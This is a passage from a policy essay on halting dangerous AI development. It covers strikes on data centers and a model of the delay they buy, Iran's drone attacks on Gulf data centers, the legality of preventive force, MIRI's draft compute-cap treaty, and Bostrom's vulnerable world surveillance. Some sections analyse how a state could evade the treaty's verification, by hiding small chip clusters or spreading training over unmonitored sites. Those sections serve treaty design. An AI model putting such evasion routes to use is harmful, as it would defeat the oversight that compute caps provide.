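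Preparing is probably wise, because leaders who have never thought about the question would have to improvise in a crisis. But preparing can also provoke the other side. The arms analyst William Hartung called striking data centers over how China might use them "the height of recklessness". The Taiwanese news channel 三立新聞網 reported in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」* that Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, threatened that China would retaliate with missiles against the American mainland. Hu doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but it's reasonable to guess that the government would consider such a response.

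Stokes's scenario is also less mutual than MAIM, since the aim is to keep China from getting AGI first. The study weakens the case for using force to do that. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost. It also says that AGI is not yet the guiding goal of China's AI community, and that its arrival might not be sudden or observable. If so, the United States would be risking war to deny China an advantage that China might not want, might be unable to use, or might already have.

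### How much time strikes would buy

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long strikes on computing power would delay a country in reaching superintelligence. It starts with the effective compute that a project needs to get there. Effective compute is raw FLOP adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the FLOP needed for the same result doubles the effective compute of every chip. The model then combines forecasts of the world's chip supply and the speed of algorithmic improvement with estimates of how much of that supply the United States and China hold. It subtracts the chips that an attacker destroys and calculates how much later the project reaches its target.

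| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Either the largest data centers or the leading chip factories | Hitting data centers alone achieves little. Hitting factories can cause nearly ten times the delay, but only if it happens early. |
| Medium | Both | The longest possible delay grows little, but late strikes lose less of their effect. |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new computing power every month | The delay is much longer, but the attacker has to keep bombing. |

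An attack in the last year of development delays superintelligence by no more than three years in any of the scenarios. For a wider range of attack dates, the model's author suggests thinking of strikes as delaying it by roughly one to five years.

Bombing data centers alone achieves little because most of the chips that will matter have not been made yet. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it but leaves the factories running. New chips would make up the loss in about seven months. Two years after the attack, the country would have 90% as many chips as it would have had without the attack.

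In the model, the defender's government can also take 90% of the surviving chips, and 90% of all later ones, and give them to the leading AI company purely for research. For example, if that company held 20% of the country's chips before the attack and spent 37% of its computing power on serving customers (the model's figure), it had about 13% of the national total for research. If the attack destroyed 80% of all the chips and the government took over the rest in this way, the company's computing power for research would rise to 18% of the original total. In the model, such a takeover nearly cancels out a medium strike, and after some minimal strikes it puts the leading company ahead of its original schedule.

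The model may understate how effective strikes would be, because it assumes that the defender pays whatever it takes to keep building at the planned rate and that its government can easily put scattered chips to work on a single project. In practice, investors and insurers would probably avoid buildings that a foreign air force was bombing. On the other hand, the model assumes that the attacker destroys what it aims at, though it would have to hit several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country. It also assumes that computing power stays concentrated in a few huge data centers, that better algorithms help equally at every scale, and that AI speeds up its own development. The figures for China are especially rough. They put its share of world computing power at about 14%, falling to 9% by the time of the strike.

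I would not put much weight on the exact number of years, but the finding that strikes delay a determined country without stopping it looks fairly robust. Strikes cannot destroy algorithms that researchers already know, and each algorithmic improvement reduces the number of chips a project needs. A three-year delay would still be far longer than the delay from any company's voluntary pause so far, and it might be enough if the two sides used the time to reach an agreement.

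A country that had just lost its data centers would probably put the next ones underground and under military control, and work hardest on systems that could defeat the attacker. Safety research could easily suffer despite the extra time. The delay would then come with serious harms and leave a more secretive and hostile project in the lead.

The results are less favorable to MAIM than to a single American strike. The country that is behind, currently China, has the most reason to attack. Yet a Chinese first strike is almost infeasible in this analysis, because China would have to destroy more sites with forces less able to reach them. China would also damage its own chip supply, since it relies heavily on Nvidia. If China cannot carry out the last step of the escalation, the United States has less reason to fear the earlier steps.

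Strikes on chip factories do the most damage early, before the defender has installed the chips it needs, but that is also when both governments have the least evidence that a dangerous system is coming. The paper does not rule out deterrence, because cyberattacks or sanctions might be enough, but nobody has measured how much delay they would cause.

### Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf

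Until 2026, attacks on commercial data centers were mostly hacking and spying. Before dawn on March 1 that year, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, according to Murphy's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*. A third data center, in Bahrain, was also damaged. The Intercept (2026) describes all of these attacks as deliberate, while Murphy is less sure that the one in Bahrain was. The drones caused structural damage and fires and cut off power to some of the equipment.

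On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a state-run bank's data center in Tehran, according to Georgia Tech. On March 31 Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets. Another drone reportedly struck an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1, and Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to attack Stargate, a large AI data center in the Emirates, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

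These attacks show that even a country whose enemies have much stronger air forces can easily damage a data center, and that private ownership gives little protection. They also weaken the case that a taboo would keep governments from attacking data centers.

We can learn much less from these strikes about MAIM. Iran was already at war, neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and the Amazon sites provided ordinary cloud services to customers across the Middle East. Sites for training AI are different, as the Modern War Institute at West Point explains, because they hold densely packed clusters of specialized chips. A government that considered them vital would also defend them better. Damage to one building might achieve little, since developers save copies of a model as training proceeds and can resume from the latest copy elsewhere.

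The attacks also raised the legal question of which data centers may be targeted. Legal analysts at Just Security write that Iran's bombardment undeniably began an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain, and that the rules for conducting it bind the aggressor and the victim equally. Under those rules, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. A data center that runs an army's software may qualify, but one that handles only shopping and email does not. A company training a powerful AI for civilian customers would be a hard case, because the attacker would fear what the system might do later.

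### The law on preventive attacks

The United Nations Charter is the main law governing whether a country may start such a conflict. Article 2(4) forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council can also authorize force, but the United States and China can each veto any resolution authorizing an attack on them.

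Training an AI system is not an armed attack, so bombing a data center in peacetime would violate Article 2(4) unless the attacker could justify it under a broad reading of self-defense. The article's ban on threats is a particular problem for MAIM, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a state may not threaten force that it could not lawfully use. The law on covert sabotage is less clear because governments disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force, though one that wrecks machinery is more likely to count than one that corrupts a file.

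Many governments and lawyers accept that a country may strike first if an attack is imminent, although others read Article 51 of the UN Charter as allowing force only after an attack has begun. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A rival's half-finished training run falls far short of this test.

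Some lawyers prefer a looser standard, which asks whether a country faces its last chance to prevent an attack. A government that feared superintelligence could make that argument more plausibly, since it might have no chance to respond later. But it would still have to show that the rival intended to attack, not merely that it would become very powerful. It would also have to wait until the last moment. This makes early strikes the hardest to defend in law, although in the strike model, strikes on chip factories work best early and have lost most of their effect by the last moment.

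The closest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, the Iraqi reactor that Yudkowsky cited in support of airstrikes. Israel said it had acted in self-defense, before the reactor could help Iraq make nuclear weapons. All fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, rejected this claim in Resolution 487, condemning the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and saying Iraq was entitled to redress. A treaty clause permitting force, such as Article XII of MIRI's draft, could give a country better legal cover for attacking another signatory, but hardly for attacking a country that had never signed.

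The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel, so a government might conclude that it would face little punishment for breaking this rule. But after the bombing, Iraq put far more money and people into a secret nuclear weapons program, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

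## A draft treaty that caps computing power and restricts research

A government has to find an AI project before bombing or sabotaging it. MIRI's draft treaty would make such projects easier to find by tracking the chips they need, and would make them illegal long before they were likely to become dangerous.

Before MIRI's draft, Miotti (2023) proposed a worldwide cap on computing power in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty would have banned AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulated those above 10^21, and required a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so everyone would have had to stop using GPT-4. The text left enforcement largely to later negotiations. MIRI's draft sets the same upper limit, but it would let people keep using existing models and covers enforcement in much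 more detail.

MIRI has published two versions of the treaty. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In November, Scher and colleagues published a longer version that gives the United States and China far more control. Both versions set the same limits on training and chips.

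### How the limits work

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Developers have released many of these models publicly and nobody can recall them, but inspectors could still prevent large changes to them.

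Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computing power goes into it. They limit computing power, measured in FLOP, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the threshold for the ban slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, because they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous. They describe the treaty's numbers as guesses.

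Because inspectors can't enforce a cap on computers they don't know about, the treaty would require every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. The largest data centers could stay where they are, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move to shared sites, where their owners could keep using them remotely.

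A new technical body would coordinate the tracking of chips from the factory onwards. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving any, update their registers every 90 days, and count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty.

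At the monitored sites, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Connecting the chips with slow cables therefore hinders training but still allows finished models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether they got the same results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

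All this assumes that existing models are safe to run. *Technical Requirements for Halting* (2025) points out that once developers have trained dangerous systems, limits on training matter less and governments have to control how people use those systems. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable of research that would substantially speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then. Under a treaty signed now, governments would probably have to monitor what people do with AI as well as how they train it, which the drafters admit would be more invasive.

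A country that suspected another of hiding a site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and until then officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

### What a small lab would have to do

Suppose a university lab owns 24 H100s and trains a new model for 30 days, using the chips at 40% of their rated speed. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the run takes

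24 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Under the draft treaty, a lab with more than 16 chips would have to move them to a monitored site. The treaty forbids breaking up a cluster to avoid this rule, for example by splitting the chips between two buildings.

The run is also above 10^22 FLOP, so the lab's government would have to report it in advance and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, even if the lab were in Brazil. They would check that it used only methods on an approved list. A lab with 16 chips could keep them on campus but would still need permission for a month-long run, since at the same rate the run would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days.

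The 24 chips would take about three years and four months to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban on training new models begins. The lab could reach that total in about 20 months by using less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the number of operations an H100 performs each second. The limit for improving an existing model would be 10^23 FLOP, which the lab would reach in about four months at the original speed.

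A small lab is unlikely to break the ban by accident, but it might often have to ask for permission. Under the September draft, the lab could go ahead if the treaty's agency did not reply within 30 days, unless the agency asked for more time. The November version sets no deadline, and either inspector could delay a harmless project indefinitely. The technical body could exempt some kinds of work, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

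### Research bans and the monitoring of researchers

The treaty would also restrict some research, because better algorithms would undercut a cap on FLOP. The November version restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across sites that inspectors don't monitor, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. The technical body would divide restricted research into controlled work, which it would monitor, and banned work, which nobody in a member country could carry out, fund, publish or teach.

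The September version restricted any improvement in the methods behind leading models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The later version covers only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. This is an improvement, though officials would still have to decide which of many small advances count.

Officials would have to monitor people to enforce these bans. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, tells them what is forbidden and punishes violations. Foreign officials would do some of the checking. In the November version, American and Chinese interviewers could question people who once worked on restricted topics or now work on something similar, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government present. The two countries could also place auditors inside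 organizations that used to do AI research or whose current work is hard to distinguish from it.

The September draft proposed monitoring these researchers' "employment status and whereabouts", while the November version mentions only their employment status. A record of who employs a scientist is much less intrusive than a record of where she goes, but the change may make little difference in practice. In a follow-up article about countries that refuse to join, MIRI writes that members should discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from traveling to rogue states, and that people who do dangerous research should know they risk arrest even if they move abroad. Officials could hardly discourage travel or make arrests without knowing where people were.

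The number of people affected depends on whom officials decide to include. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, around a million work for the main chip companies, and several million or more know at least the basics of AI. The drafters hope to stay near the lower end of that range, but they concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI. That possibility would give a worried government a reason to keep extending the list.

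The people on the list would have few protections. Researchers could ask which topics are forbidden, and officials would have to keep sensitive information as confidential as possible. But the draft omits the details that would matter most to a former AI researcher. It sets no date after which she can expect to be left alone, provides no court where she could object, and leaves open what happens if she refuses an interview. The draft is meant as an illustration and leaves many details for later, and national law might fill these gaps.

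The penalties could be severe. The drafters mention the prison sentences that American law provides for disclosing nuclear secrets, and suggest that countries consider extending crimes against humanity to cover anyone who deliberately tries to build superintelligence. MIRI also wants to fund safer work for AI developers, following the example of the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. These are good ideas, but the center is a better precedent for paying researchers than for monitoring them, since Soviet scientists applied for its money.

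Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers. They reply that the current path is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give perhaps one to ten people unrivaled power. This danger is a good reason to prefer the treaty to doing nothing, but it doesn't justify every power in the draft. A treaty that gave researchers a right of appeal would prevent that concentration of power just as well.

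### Who decides

The two versions differ most in who runs the system.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governing council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China at first, each with a veto |
| Challenge inspections | A majority of the council approves them | Both countries must approve them |
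| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency reviews it, and silence for 30 days usually counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Information about declared training | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares it with the United States and China |
| Amendments | Any member country can block them | Only council members can block them |

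Scher and colleagues say that the new arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union. The comparison helps explain why two countries that distrust each other might cooperate. But the Allies faced a visible foreign army, while the danger here would come partly from the members' own companies, and MIRI admits that the threat is not external in the usual sense.

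The veto weakens inspections where they matter most, because the United States and China are the countries best able to run a secret project and each could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. In MIRI's November version, one vote out of two is enough to stop an inspection. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious, but neither is as good as inspecting the building from inside.

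### When members could use force

Article XII allows a member to take what the treaty calls a protective action when there is "credible evidence" that anyone in any country is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty or is about to. The action can be a cyberattack, the seizure of chips, or a military attack on AI hardware, and it must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the member must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

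The attacking member must keep harm to civilians low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement naming its target and the conditions under which it will stop. It must end the action once the technical body certifies that the forbidden work has stopped. The other members promise not to retaliate.

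These conditions are stricter than anything in Yudkowsky's TIME article, but the exception for emergencies is large, because a government that fears superintelligence will usually believe it has little time. It also doesn't need permission, because the council reviews an action only afterwards. In the November version, the council could not rule against the United States or China without that country's own vote. The conditions are promises between members and do not change the law on preventive force for countries that never signed.

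The treaty makes "credible evidence" easier to establish. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI without authorization and in violation of the training limits "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence, so a government doesn't need to show that the system is dangerous. This presumption makes sense for a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, but it arguably also covers the university lab if it starts its 30-day run without telling anyone. Attacking the lab would clearly be disproportionate, but the lab would legally be under the same suspicion as a secret military project.

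Scher and colleagues defend writing these measures into the treaty. They argue that governments that understood the danger would probably use force anyway, and that explicit rules deter cheating and limit abuse. Their precedents include the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They add that precedents show only that countries can take such actions, and don't establish that the actions will work.

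### Would cheating be too hard to detect?

Satellites can detect large data centers and their power lines, and chipmakers have records of their customers. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Their schedule for finding clusters roughly matches the time each cluster would need to reach the banned level of computation.

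| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When officials should have found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This is a clever way to set priorities, though it conflicts with the treaty's own text, which gives countries 120 days to consolidate every cluster above the limit. It also assumes owners mostly cooperate. A government that wanted to cheat would not report its chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China. If China gathered 100,000 of them at one site, it could break the ban in under three hours, but the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts, which would be hard to hide.

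A thousand chips would be much easier to hide, but they would need about 16 years to match Grok 4. The treaty could therefore still work despite a little cheating, at least with today's methods. That margin shrinks if a cheat starts from an existing model and skips most of the work. A cheat could also spread the training over many clusters of 16 chips or fewer, which MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines. Networking such clusters to train one model would be illegal, but inspectors would not be watching any of the sites.

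Even willing countries may not accept enough inspection. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. Daley argues that the access that reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets, and that AI could make this worse because better analysis of the inspectors' data would reveal more secrets as well as more cheating.

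MIRI's limit of 20 inspections a year looks ambitious by comparison. To deal with the problem of secrecy, the draft treaty allows lighter physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centers. Governments would find this easier to accept, but a secret project would most likely be at one of those sites. The drafters rely on whistleblowers to reveal some of what the checks miss, and admit that it is hard to predict how well the system would work.

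MIRI would deny chips to countries outside the treaty, ban imports of their AI services, and offer them access to the members' computers if they joined. The chips these countries already have would gradually wear out. MIRI concedes that better algorithms developed outside the treaty could eventually cancel the members' advantage in chips, but expects that to take a poorly equipped country many years.

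### Would better algorithms defeat the caps?

If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, the caps will not be effective for long. A model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a lab could then train it on 16 H100s in a week or two without seeking permission. The limit is already out of date, because at that rate a run of 10^24 FLOP now achieves about as much as a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP did in August 2025, and that larger figure is more than DeepSeek-V3 used.

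MIRI's main reply is the research ban, which should slow the decline. The treaty also provides for testing the models labs may train, so that officials would notice if small models were becoming more capable. The head of the technical body could then lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. This is a sensible way to deal with gradual progress if the technical body gets accurate information.

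The treaty would not help much against a sudden breakthrough. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* stresses how uncertain the dangerous level of computing power is. One reader of MIRI's explanation thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 chip could perform in about 27 hours. The reader concluded that nobody could enforce a limit that low and that a plan should not depend on one.

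The reader may well be wrong about the number, but Scher and colleagues have no good answer if the reader is right. They note that people learn from far less data than current AI needs, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. They also concede that the treaty would fail if a kind of AI that needs little computing power succeeded. The caps are useful only if building superintelligence continues to require a lot of computing power until researchers learn how to make it safe.

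### Do the research bans restrict speech?

The draft treaty would require its members to stop people from publishing or teaching banned research. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

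Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary for the caps to last. They would keep the bans narrow and begin with funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid some dangerous experiments with DNA. The conference shows that scientists sometimes accept limits, but those biologists set the limits themselves.

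They also cite as a precedent the United States' use of arms export rules to restrict encryption until 1996. That example should worry them, because strong encryption spread around the world anyway. AI methods are also ideas and code, so they could spread just as easily. The bans would probably slow research a good deal by driving it out of universities and large companies, but people would still have the knowledge they had already gained.

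It would also be hard to keep the bans narrow. The halt is meant to give researchers time to make AI safe, but safety research often makes AI more useful. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models safer, and it then helped make ChatGPT a success. An official who had to classify that work beforehand could reasonably have called it either safety research or a dangerous advance.

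### How would the halt end?

The treaty has no expiry date, and its articles contain no test for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions in the accompanying report, including a "years-long track record" of solving problems in AI safety, a consensus that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Miotti's treaty was a little clearer, since it let an international agency lift the cap once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

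Under the November version, the United States and China would both have to agree before anyone could build superintelligence, so either could prolong the halt forever. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms make sense if one project could kill everyone, but it is hard to imagine who would make the United States or China obey them.

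MIRI replies that nobody knows how long the safety problem will take to solve. Five years might be enough, but MIRI would rather prepare for decades and let world leaders end the agreement early. The council would hold a review conference every three years. MIRI also presents the agreement as a temporary halt that allows time to solve the problems. That seems sincere, and a fixed end date would be reckless if the problem were still unsolved by then.

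It is less clear how anyone could meet the conditions. During the halt, researchers would build their track record on models no more capable than the treaty allowed, and methods that work on those might fail on a superintelligence. Testing the methods on stronger systems would mean relaxing the halt before anyone knew it was safe. MIRI's suggested conditions include a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI, so MIRI seems to accept that somebody will eventually have to take this risk.

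## Global surveillance in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

MIRI's draft treaty would fail against dangerous AI that ran on ordinary computers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a more general version of this problem, in which someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction with materials that are already everywhere. He argues that governments would then need to be able to watch everybody, all the time. People who cite him often get wrong whether he thinks governments should do so.

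### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Once a ball is drawn, people can't put it back. Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black ball through luck, not wise policy.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history that he calls "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the alternative history, the physicist Leo Szilard realizes in the 1930s that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal are enough. The US government could ban nuclear physics, but it couldn't explain why without giving the secret away, and the students it expelled would speculate about the reason.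 In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, a few cities are destroyed, and the government might then confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, and execute people on the spot for having the wrong materials.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That is his name for the present state of the world, and it has three features:

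- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

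Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

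Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is hard to refute because it covers every technology that anyone might ever invent. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin inert coating. Nothing there burns naturally, so the inhabitants would not know about fire until they had learned a lot of chemistry. Then one of them could start a fire that consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, but the example shows why a long safe history is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

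### Which dangers call for surveillance

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and they need different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes | Preventive policing, plus global governance where states refuse to do it |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, gain strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
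| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real thing | Global governance, usually with penalties after the fact |
| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, devastating flaw | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | More caution before the first use |

Scientists have made mistakes of the kind Type 0 describes, on a smaller scale. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because American scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

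The easier an attack is, the less destructive it has to be to count as a Type 1 vulnerability. If five people with moderate skills needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

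Only the Type 1 vulnerability clearly requires governments to watch everyone. In Type 2a, the dangerous actors are mostly governments. Bostrom notes that stronger control at home may have made past wars worse, since states used it to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

### Why the milder remedies fall short

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing, and global governance. He rejects halting all invention because it is unrealistic and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, but this only delays the danger if destroying remains easier than defending.

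Bostrom is also pessimistic about changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, and the number needed is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, and so on up to a million. The 1,000 then have a 50% chance of being enough. With 500, the chance is still log(500) ÷ log(1,000,000), or about 45%.

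That leaves policing and global governance, and guarding against a pathogen that one person could release would require both. A single country that declined to monitor its citizens could doom all the others. Bostrom writes that such a country would be a "delinquent member of the international community" even if it acted out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy. Yudkowsky reasons the same way about a lone country with data centers, but Bostrom's argument applies to every kitchen and garage. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, global governance could consist of one dominant superpower imposing the necessary measures on everyone else.

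### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive preventive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that operates day and night. A "freedom officer" there can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them, as in most buildings and vehicles.

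The system has some safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other people and programs watch the officers. In a note, Bostrom suggests showing an anonymous feed to 100 random citizens and telling the authorities only if at least ten of the citizens want an investigation. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways someone could use such a system.

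Bostrom calculates that if the price of surveillance fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year. He thinks the savings from preventing ordinary crime would plausibly exceed the cost.

However, $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of its cost. If one officer were on duty for every 1,000 people, covering every hour of the week would take about five employees. The full budget for those 1,000 people would be $140,000, or $28,000 per employee, even if none of it were spent on cameras. The system would therefore need to leave most of the watching to AI. That is more plausible now than it was in 2019, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of mass surveillance.

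The system would also take many years to build, while there might be only hours or days of warning before a new danger. Bostrom infers that in some scenarios it would have to exist before anyone knew it was needed. He discusses the option of building it early and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that creating it would be risky even if nobody intends to turn the key.

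### Does Bostrom recommend it?

Bostrom writes that he "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against measures such as mass government surveillance. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of these measures, but warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor. Futurism's *Big Brother* overstated his position when it reported him as arguing that mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity from its own technology.

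Bostrom does claim a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The freedom tag illustrates what a government might need in the worst cases. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, criticizes the surveillance idea but defends Bostrom on this point, because the measures Bostrom discusses become more severe only as the threat does.

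Still, Bostrom thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, so his reason for such policies always has some weight, and he says it should make people more favorable to them than they were before. He also published the argument in a policy journal, below a list of policy implications, one of which is that a general defense against easily made weapons would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". A busy official could easily miss the condition attached to it. Critics have a good point about the presentation, but some are wrong to call the freedom tag "Bostrom's plan".

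Bostrom's practical advice is much milder. He suggests starting with background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, closer tracking of materials, and having a few well-monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting everyone own a machine that does it. These measures are closer to the draft treaty's monitoring of chips and researchers than to making everyone wear a camera.

### How far the argument concerns AI

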